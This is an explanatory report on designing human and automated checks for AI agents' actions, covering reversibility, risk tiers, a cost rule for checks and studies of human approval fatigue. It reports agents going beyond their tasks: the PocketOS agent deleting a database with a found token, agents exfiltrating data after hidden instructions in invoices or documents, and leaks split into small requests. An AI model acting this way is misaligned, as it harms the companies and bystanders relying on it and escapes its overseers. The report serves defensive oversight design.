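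Closing a browser tab can be irreversible if the tab contains unsaved writing. In tests of three browsers, reopening a closed tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. The name of an action, such as "close tab", therefore doesn't reliably indicate how reversible it is.

### Saving a copy first

An agent's operator can make some actions reversible by saving the existing state before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi allow this to lower an action to R1 only if the operator specifies what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and the system confirms that the copy exists before the call runs. If saving fails, the action keeps its original class.

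In one test, a database command that is normally R4 became reversible once the researchers had saved the old values. They could restore those values even after someone had changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the researchers' safeguard kept the newer value instead of undoing the command.

Saving a copy doesn't help with payments or disclosure, and it removed few approval requests in the replay. Of 59 calls that added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for skipping approval. That removed one request from the harmless runs and 14 from the runs with planted instructions. The method still stopped all 29 attack actions, but it would have barely reduced interruptions in normal use. The benefit could be larger for an agent that mostly edits private files.

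A delay, such as the 48-hour wait that Railway added, can have a similar effect to a copy. This fits Zhai and colleagues' argument that a better model cannot undo an irreversible action, so developers have to change the tools instead. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a way to roll back actions in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

An agent that has a way to recover may not use it properly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on tasks such as renewing a subscription. In some trials, the payment went through but the confirmation was lost, so the agent could not tell whether it had paid. The models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but when a confirmation was lost in tasks they could otherwise do, they recovered only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried duplicated a completed action in 53% of trials,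 for example by charging a customer twice.

Some services prevent duplicate actions by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. With these keys, recovery on a wire transfer task rose from 65% to 100%. But only three of the twelve test tasks used a service that recognized the keys. On the other nine, the agent could still pay twice even if it attached a key to every request.

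## Sorting agent actions into tiers by harm and reversibility

A company that sorts its agent's actions only by how easily someone can undo them will check many harmless actions and miss some dangerous ones. It also has to judge how much harm each action could do, which Waghmare and Sufi's classes R0 to R4 leave out.

### Where reversibility misleads

Suppose a maintenance agent at a hospital turns off the system patients use to call a nurse, installs an update, and turns the system back on ten minutes later with the same settings. If a patient fell during those ten minutes and couldn't call for help, restoring the system doesn't undo the harm to her.

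An irreversible action can also be trivial. An agent can't unsend the message "Thanks, we have your invoice" after a supplier has read it, but if it wrote to the wrong supplier, a one-line apology is enough. If every irreversible action needed a person's approval, reviewers would spend much of their time on such messages.

Reading can lead to harm, but a scale based on reversibility ranks it lowest because it changes nothing. An agent can leak what it has read or use it to do damage. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database with a token it had found by reading an unrelated file. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists reading first among twelve classes of action, ordered from mildest to most dangerous. It marks the reversibility of reading as not applicable, and a footnote excludes data leaks and theft from its scope. The paper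 rates data sensitivity separately and acknowledges that sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier.

Granting access is the opposite case to the one-line message. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but by then the recipient may have copied files or created new accounts. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the harm an agent does when an attacker manipulates it. Actions that expand someone's privileges rank highest, followed by actions that affect another party, and then by irreversible actions that affect only the user. Sharing a file therefore ranks above deleting one, even if the deleted file can't be restored. This order seems right for access, but it ignores the size of the harm, so sending a stranger a greeting ranks above permanently deleting all the user's own files.

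*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should limit how far a company automates an action:

- how much harm a wrong action does
- whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it
- whether there is time for a competent person to review it
- whether anything independent of the agent can verify it
- whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads

The paper calls reversibility the most important of these because it "converts an error into a cost". This applies to a bad file edit, which can be undone, but not to the patient's fall.

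### When a check pays

All five properties affect whether a check is worth its cost, and a simple rule shows how. A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *b*

Here *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *d* is the detection rate, and *L* is the loss that remains after any recovery, plus the cost of the recovery. The cost of one check is *c*, the false alarm rate is *f*, and the loss from stopping a correct action is *b*. The left side is the average loss a check prevents, and the right side is the cost of the check, including its false alarms.

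Severity and reversibility both enter through *L*. An attacker's influence raises *p*, a good independent source of evidence raises *d*, and urgency raises *b*.

Suppose an agent proposes a transfer to a payee the company has never paid. One such transfer in 500 is wrong, and a wrong one costs $40,000 after bank recoveries. A human check takes $5 worth of time and catches 70% of the wrong transfers. It also stops 5% of the correct ones, and each of those delays costs $20. On average, the check prevents 0.002 × 0.7 × $40,000 = $56 of losses and costs $5 + 0.998 × 0.05 × $20, or about $6, so it is worthwhile.

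Now suppose the agent proposes to edit a file that the company can restore. One edit in 50 is wrong, but a wrong edit costs only $10 to find and fix. With the same detection rate, a check prevents 0.02 × 0.7 × $10 = $0.14 of losses per edit. A human check that costs $1 loses money even if it never causes a false alarm. A checker model might cost $0.01 per edit and stop 0.4% of correct edits, at a cost of $2 each. Its total cost is $0.01 + 0.98 × 0.004 × $2, or just under $0.02, which is less than the losses it prevents. Only the transfer justifies a human check, even though the edit is ten times as likely to be wrong.

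False alarms account for more than 40% of the model's cost in this example. If the model stopped 7% of correct edits, it would cost about $0.15 per edit, more than it saves. A company comparing two checker models should therefore look at their false alarm rates before their prices.

The rule also assumes that a check catches expensive errors as often as cheap ones. Suppose half of the wrong transfers are mistyped account numbers that the bank rejects, costing $50 each, and the other half are frauds costing $79,950 each. The average loss is still $40,000. A checker who catches every typo and 40% of the frauds has a detection rate of 70%, but prevents about $32 of losses per transfer instead of the $56 calculated from the average loss. A checker who catches every typo but no frauds has a detection rate of 50% and prevents five cents of losses per transfer.

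An earlier check lowers both *p* and *d*. Suppose a checker model has caught 70% of the wrong transfers, so that about 6 in 10,000 of those remaining are wrong, and these errors are likely to be harder to catch. In the 2026 nurse trial, a second nurse caught only about a third of what the first had missed. If the person checking the transfers does equally well, she prevents an average of 0.0006 × ⅓ × $40,000 = $8 in losses per transfer, at a cost of about $6. The human check is therefore barely worth its cost after a good model check, although it would be well worth it on its own.

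### What the rule leaves out

The obvious objection is that nobody knows *p*, especially for a new agent. But a company doesn't need an exact figure, only a judgment about whether *p* is above the break-even point:

*p* > (*c* + *f* × *b*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *b*)

The check on the transfer breaks even at an error rate of about 1 in 4,700, so it would still be worthwhile if the company had overestimated the error rate ninefold. For the file edit, a human check is justified only if at least 1 edit in 7 is wrong, compared with about 1 in 390 for a model check. Many decisions will be this clear even with poor estimates.

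The objection is stronger when someone is trying to cheat the company. Criminals who learn that some kind of payment goes unchecked will send more invoices of that kind, so the error rate the company measured while checking every payment may not last once it stops.

The value of a check is even harder to estimate for rare disasters. Suppose an agent has run 10,000 database commands without destroying anything important. The true chance of disaster could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000 per command. If a disaster would cost $5 million, a check that catches 70% of them is worth anything from almost nothing to $1,050 per command. The company can't narrow that range without running many more commands and risking the disaster itself. The average value is also a poor guide for a company that a single loss would bankrupt, since it wouldn't survive to benefit from the savings on the other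 commands.

The rule also leaves out who bears the loss. The people who arrived to collect rental cars on the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion hadn't chosen the agent and didn't benefit from it. A company that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low. Even if it counts everyone's losses, the rule lets it save a few dollars per action by exposing strangers to a small risk of serious harm, as long as the savings exceed the expected losses. Many people would reject that trade if the harm were an injury.

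### Checking some actions by category

For these cases, a company can do what ISMP does with high-alert drugs and choose which actions to check by how much harm an error would do, regardless of how often errors happen. Good candidates for a mandatory check are payments to a new account, disclosures of personal data, changes to access rights, and anything that disables a safety system. The company doesn't have to estimate *p* for these actions, and it can't remove the check just because a year has passed without an accident.

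The categories should be as narrow as ISMP's entry for sterile water in large containers. For example, "payments to an account the company has not paid before" is more useful than "payments". A long list of broad categories would lead to the hurried checks that ISMP warns about.

An action's category also doesn't determine which check to use, and a person's approval isn't always the best protection against a severe error. The cost rule still helps compare checks. If a $5 phone call catches 90% of frauds and a $5 invoice review catches 20%, the company should choose the phone call, even if it doesn't know how common fraud is.

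### Published schemes

Most published schemes have three or four tiers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends three in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, based on impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval. Medium-risk actions run with the operator's knowledge. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. AWS advises companies to enforce the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, and to filter out actions that break policy before they reach a reviewer. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* matches an agent's autonomy to reversibility, regulation and "blast radius", meaning how much an error could affect.

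This guidance is sensible, but it leaves customers to set the thresholds for "medium" and "high" risk, which is the hard part. It also gives no data on whether companies that use tiers have fewer accidents.

The middle tier is the weakest part of these schemes. A notification prevents harm only if someone reads it while the action can still be stopped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a short window, such as 30 seconds, in which the user can cancel. That may work when the user is at the screen, but not when the agent works overnight. A company should therefore either make the window long enough for someone to respond or use the middle tier only for actions it would be willing to leave unchecked.

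The schemes also need a default for actions that nobody has classified. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then approves those on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person. A person therefore checks new kinds of action until someone decides they don't need checking.

#### Twelve classes for financial services

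Hsu and colleagues proposed much more specific classes in a September 2026 working draft. These start with reading, analyzing and drafting, followed by internal records, outside messages, moving money and filing reports with regulators. The last two classes are changing access or infrastructure, and delegating, for example by giving another agent credentials.

In this list, Hsu and colleagues class moving money as irreversible and placing a trade that the bank can still cancel as partially reversible. They label access changes "irreversible and risk-amplifying". An administrator can usually change a permission back, so "irreversible" isn't quite accurate, but the ranking reflects what someone could do with the permission in the meantime. In effect, the scale includes severity, although they describe it as organized by reversibility.

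They would have a bank record which classes of action an agent may and may not use, along with the agent's autonomy, its setting and the controls around it, rather than attach a fixed check to each class. Considering the action alone, they regard a fully autonomous agent that only reads as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. This comparison is a useful reminder that human approval doesn't make every action safe.

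#### Four tiers and 177 incidents

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes four tiers based on stakes and reversibility. The agent acts alone in the lowest tier, notifies the user in the next and waits for approval in the third. The top tier contains catastrophic or irreversible actions, which the agent may take only if several people authorize them.

The schemes often treat the same action differently, as a comparison with Singapore's guidance shows. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and updated it in June.

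| Action | Hsu and colleagues: reversibility | Bahidika: oversight | IMDA: human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Not applicable | Log only | If it is outside the agent's usual work |
| Update an internal record | Reversible | Usually notify | If the data is sensitive |
| Email someone outside | Hard to reverse | Notify or approve | Yes, as an irreversible action |
| Make a payment | Irreversible | Notify for a scheduled bill, approve or forbid for larger sums | Yes, as an irreversible action |

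Bahidika's treatment of payments is the most practical, because a scheduled bill and a large transfer to a stranger don't carry the same risk.

Bahidika then applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI. Of its 1,449 incidents, 177 had the labels needed to assign a tier. Under the framework, 121 of these fell in the lowest tier, 9 in the second, 6 in the third and 41 (23%) in the top tier, where an agent may not act alone.

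The pilot's result is weak evidence that the tiers work. The pilot assigned tiers based on how autonomous the system was and how much harm followed, without considering reversibility. Every incident with severe harm automatically went into the top tier, so the 23% is just the share of incidents that were severe. But a company has to choose a tier before it knows how an action will turn out. The database also contains no ordinary successful actions, so we can't tell from the pilot how often the framework would have stopped something useful.

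The pilot also classifies 15 severe incidents involving low-autonomy systems inconsistently. The scoring table puts them in the top tier, but under a later analysis the user would only have received a notification. Bahidika defines low autonomy as a person individually approving each consequential action. If the database's labels fit that definition, more than a third of the severe incidents happened after a person had approved the action, and another approval might not have prevented them.

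#### One company's tiers

IMDA presents a case study of Dayos, a Singapore company whose agent handles internal IT support requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests fell into a tier that the agent handles without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases.

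The third question is a good addition, because a check doesn't protect anyone if reviewers lack the time to do it properly. But "access requests" are in the first tier while "permission modifications" are in the third, and both can give someone new powers. By "access requests", Dayos may mean routine access to standard software. If not, the safeguards are weak. In the first tier, the agent proposes a solution and the person who made the request confirms it, so someone asking for access they shouldn't have would confirm their own request. A reviewer audits a sample of these actions every two weeks, and that person could copy files before the next audit.

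### Rules that require a second verifier

The EU AI Act requires two people to check an AI system's output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a list of names. Under *Article 14(5)*, an organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A checker model doesn't count as one of the two, because the law specifies "natural persons".

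The requirement has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The requirement is also weaker than an independent double check in a hospital. The law's introductory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the two people may include the person operating the system. The article requires them to verify the match separately but doesn't expressly forbid telling the second person what the first concluded. If the person in the camera image closely resembles someone on the list, both verifiers could make the same mistake because they are comparing the same two photographs.

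No organization has to follow the two-person rule yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the rule now applies from December 2, 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products has until August 2, 2028. Systems already in use by the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

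An agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, so neither this rule nor the Act's general human oversight requirements would cover it. Hsu and colleagues note that the model risk guidance US federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes agentic AI.

Singapore's framework applies directly to agents but is voluntary. Conventus Law describes it as an addition to the country's non-binding guidance. IMDA recommends human approval, for which one person is enough, for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments.

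The framework has two further triggers that a list of action types would miss. One is unusual behavior, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The other is a limit the user sets, such as an amount above which purchases need approval. IMDA also advises companies to refuse an action by default if no policy covers it or the approver is unreachable.

### Small actions that add up

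Suppose a company's agent needs a person's approval for any payment above $10,000. A criminal who knows this can send five invoices for $9,600 each instead of one for $48,000. The agent pays all five without approval because each is below the limit.

An agent can cause serious harm through a series of actions that each look minor, which Bahidika calls "tier laundering." For example, an agent reads a file of login credentials and then sends 25 small web requests that together leak the whole file. Bahidika proposes keeping running counts of sensitive reads, changes and outside contacts. Each new action then gets the highest of three tiers: its own tier, the tier of any known pattern that the recent actions match, and the approval tier if a count has passed its limit. Bahidika hasn't tested this. A list of known patterns will miss new ones, but the counts don't depend on recognizing a pattern.

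A cumulative limit restricts how much an agent can do before someone has to look. If the company also limits unapproved payments to $10,000 per supplier over any seven days, the second $9,600 invoice will wait for approval, and the company will lose one payment instead of five. The details matter:

- The period should be the last seven days, not a calendar week. Otherwise the agent could pay $9,600 late on Sunday and again early on Monday.
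- A limit per supplier doesn't help if the criminal invents 30 suppliers, who could collect $288,000 between them. A companywide limit of $50,000 a day would stop the sixth payment.
- The count should cover all the company's agents. As Hsu and colleagues point out, one agent can retrieve data, another can prepare a transaction and a third can submit it, so that no single agent performs the whole action.

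These limits cap losses but don't identify which payments are wrong. The first $9,600 has already been paid when the second invoice triggers a check, and a busy month of legitimate bills will also trigger checks. A patient criminal could collect $9,600 a week from the same fake supplier, or about $500,000 a year, so a company still needs someone to review the smaller payments afterwards.

In another of IMDA's case studies, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, authorizes a maximum payroll total each month before the payroll agent starts work. The maximum equals base salaries plus a margin, and hardware blocks any payment that would exceed it. This prevents the agent from paying the whole staff twice, unless the margin is very large, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from paying one employee's salary to another, because the total would be the same.

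Small errors can add up even without an attacker. The recoverable file edit was not worth a $1 human check because a wrong edit cost only $10. But if an agent misunderstands an instruction and applies it to 4,000 files, the loss is $40,000. The errors all come from one decision, so a person can check it once, before the first edit. If 1 such plan in 50 is wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones, the check prevents an average of $560 in losses per plan, which makes it worthwhile even though checking each edit isn't.

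### Tiers for an agent that handles invoices

Suppose an agent reads and files a company's incoming invoices, writes to suppliers and prepares payments. The table sorts six actions the agent could take into four tiers: those that only need to be logged, those a model must check, those a person must approve, and those the agent may not take.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Main danger | Tier |
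|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | Hidden instructions, or a later leak | Log only |
| Label an invoice | Yes | Misfiling | Log only |
| Email a supplier | No | Disclosing data or making a promise | Model check, or a person for riskier messages |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Paying a criminal | A person, every time |
| Pay an invoice | Usually not | Paying the wrong party or amount | Model check for routine payments, a person for the rest |
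| Permanently delete ledger records | No | Losing the accounts | Barred |

**Reading an invoice** is the agent's basic job, and checking every read would take more effort than it is worth. An invoice may contain hidden instructions from an attacker, but the danger lies in what the agent does after reading them. The company should limit the agent to the invoice folder and require checks on actions that could do damage, such as sending email and making payments.

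**Labeling** errors cost almost nothing. If 1 label in 50 is wrong and each error takes $1 of someone's time to correct, a model that catches 70% of the errors saves 1.4 cents per label. With the costs in the file-edit example, the check would cost about 1.8 cents per label, which is more than it saves. This applies only to labels that help people find things. If marking an invoice "approved" causes another program to pay it, the label belongs in the same tier as payments.

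Sending an email is irreversible, but most emails are harmless acknowledgments. A checker model can look for exceptions, such as a message containing another supplier's prices. A person should check any email that goes to an address not on file, has an attachment, or commits the company to something. IMDA's guidance would have a person approve every email, which seems excessive for routine acknowledgments.

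**Changing a supplier's bank details** shows most clearly why reversibility alone can't determine an action's tier. Anyone with access can restore the old account number in seconds, but if a criminal requested the change, the next payment goes to the criminal. A supplier that bills $18,000 a month might not complain until two invoices are overdue, by which time the company has lost $36,000. Even if only 1 change in 1,000 is fraudulent, a check that catches 70% of the fraudulent changes prevents an average of about $25 in losses per change. The company should check every change of this kind regardless of that estimate, because it can't know how often criminals will try. The person approving the change has to confirm it with the supplier using contact details already on file.

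**Payments** need two tiers because the risk depends on where the money goes. A payment is routine if it goes to an account the company has paid before, matches an order and stays within the cumulative limits. Suppose 1 routine payment in 2,000 is wrong, and the loss is $2,000 because the supplier usually returns most of an overpayment. A check that catches 70% of the errors prevents an average of $0.70 of losses per payment, which justifies a model check costing about $0.09, including false alarms, but not a $6 human check. A payment to a new account is the $40,000 case, where a human check prevents an average of $56 of losses per payment.

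A person should also review the first payment after a supplier's bank details change, even if the company has used the supplier for years. Otherwise, if the first check misses a fraudulent change, the criminal's account would become a known one and payments to it would look routine.

**Permanent deletion of ledger records** should not be available to the agent, because processing an invoice never requires it. Removing the tool is also more reliable than requiring approval, just as a syringe that doesn't fit the wrong line is more reliable than a second nurse checking the line. If the company ever needs to delete old records, two people can do it themselves after confirming that a copy exists somewhere the agent can't reach.

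## People as second checkers

In the invoice example, the riskiest actions wait for a person's approval. That approval counts as a second check only if the person examines the action before clicking. The prompt holds the action until someone other than the agent decides, but it doesn't ensure that they examine it. Even someone who reads the prompt carefully is usually doing a primed check, because the prompt shows the agent's proposed action and offers only the choice to allow or refuse it.

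### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user to approve each command, or it can run in "auto mode", where an AI model checks each action instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the two.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

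The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated checker blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest of this table:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
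| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

These testers would have added little to the automated check, as the right-hand column shows. Of the 116 commands the checker allowed, they caught 6, so their conditional miss rate was 95%. Using both checks would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their misses had been unrelated to the checker's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the checker were probably harder for people to recognize too.

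The experiment is good evidence that people who approve commands routinely can miss an obvious danger, but a developer working on her own code might catch it more often than the 13.6% measured here. The testers had nothing to lose, and some may have assumed that a command couldn't do real damage in a study, though knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

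Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept fewer prompts. It also doesn't report a false alarm rate for the testers or the checker, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same thing, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, a model found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and people working on riskier systems may have been more likely to keep manual approval. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

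People did much better in a browser game that asked them to approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers about 409,000 decisions. But the players knew to look for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. They also blocked many harmless commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

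A low detection rate can make a check cost more than it saves. In the earlier example of a transfer to a new payee, a reviewer who caught 70% of wrong transfers prevented an average of $56 in losses per transfer, at a cost of about $6. A reviewer who caught 13.6% would prevent about $11. One who caught 5% would prevent $4, which is less than the $5 worth of time she would still spend on the check.

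### What approval rates can show

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This might be because people read the plans but approve the prompts without reading them.

The 97% approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully users review commands, because most prompts are for harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for wrong commands and users reject 30. Those 30 rejections could include all 10 wrong commands or none of them. Careful and careless reviewers can therefore have the same approval rate, and telling them apart requires knowing which commands were wrong, as the researchers did in the experiment.

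The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence that people are paying attention, because people who approved plans reflexively wouldn't reject that many. But developers often reject a plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement, so this rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

Many dangerous steps aren't in the plan a person approves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later call. At PocketOS, a plan to fix a login problem in the test system would have looked sensible, and the agent decided to delete a volume only after it ran into trouble.

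Reviewing plans may still prevent some errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions when oversight was based on plans. But the people using plans were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible.

Many users don't want to review each command, and their settings are stronger evidence of this than the 97% figure. According to Anthropic, about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 43% of active command-line users have rules that let the agent run almost any code without asking. These users aren't doing a second check of those commands.

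Experienced users seem to replace approval with monitoring. Anthropic studied millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may simply be changing a default they never liked (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026).

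Anthropic is probably right that requiring approval of every action could "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". This supports asking for approval less often, but it doesn't justify relying on people to interrupt the agent, because an interruption would have come too late at PocketOS.

### Looking without finding

People can also miss errors when they try to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code passed the basic tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects that had a recorded result (39%).

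They had done some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but often the wrong kind. In one task, the agent's code calculated a customer's bill and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't realize what it meant. Their confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

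These participants were reviewing finished code rather than approving actions, and some defects were much harder to find than others. But they weren't dealing with dozens of prompts, and two thirds of their tasks contained a defect. So neither too many requests nor too few errors can explain why they missed so many.

### Fatigue, trust and rare errors

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as requests for approval accumulate. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 80 in which users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because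 nobody counted the sessions without damage.

Overreliance on automation is a different problem, in which a person who has seen a system succeed repeatedly starts to accept its output instead of looking for independent evidence. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task since the failure. The second group had only six people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a single success may restore misplaced trust.

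The rarity of errors also matters, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. In a classic experiment using an artificial baggage screening task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. One reason is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

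Adding more reviewers won't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labeling images missed more targets as targets became rarer, and that combining several people's answers didn't remove the bias. In one condition with 10% prevalence, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and the combined answers did even worse because a majority vote amplifies an error that most voters make.

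Most of this research involves images, and reading a command is a different task. But the effect would help explain why players in the browser game, where a third of the commands were threats, did so much better than Anthropic's testers, who each saw one threat. It also means that if an agent's error rate falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, its human reviewer will probably miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

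The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits all of these explanations. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester was more tired, had more reason to trust the agent and had learned that danger was rare. A break would reduce the tiredness, but errors would still be rare.

### Planted test errors

Weapons are rare in baggage, so airports use a system called threat image projection to insert pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. An officer who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system. Airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many threats. Some of the pictures look unrealistic, which could make them less useful.

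Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to search for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment with 32 people, adding planted targets raised the detection rate for real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback alone.

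But the planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. If a company tests its payment reviewers only with misread digits, they may become good at catching those but still miss forged invoices.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, breast screening with added test cases was no more sensitive than double screening.

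Anthropic's experiment used the same basic technique, and an agent's operator could use it to test its own reviewers. The operator would put a wrong action in an approval prompt and make sure approving it does nothing. Suppose a company plants 20 wrong payments over several months and the reviewer stops 14. Her measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Even that wide range is far more informative than an approval rate.

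Planting enough errors to improve attention would take more of the reviewer's time. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, one image in six was a planted target. At that rate, someone who reviews 60 real requests a day would also get 12 fake ones, and the extra prompts could increase fatigue.

### When a person's check adds something

People are more likely to catch an error when they have few requests to review, but reducing the number of requests isn't enough. Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also found that fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions. Its 113 participants, who didn't work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for.

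People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the 7 unrequested ones. Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They got about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the prompts they saw for unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the first group. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, though, because people who had banned a type of action never saw prompts for it.

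The reviewer must also be able to tell what the action will do. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. In the browser game, players missed 52.5% of the attacks hidden behind a familiar script name, even though the game had shown them the script's contents just above the prompt. They missed 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run malicious code.

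*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer has to know where the data came from to spot the problem.

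Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, using one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
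| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, although half the requests were unsafe. In normal use, where unsafe requests are much rarer, people would probably miss a larger share of them.

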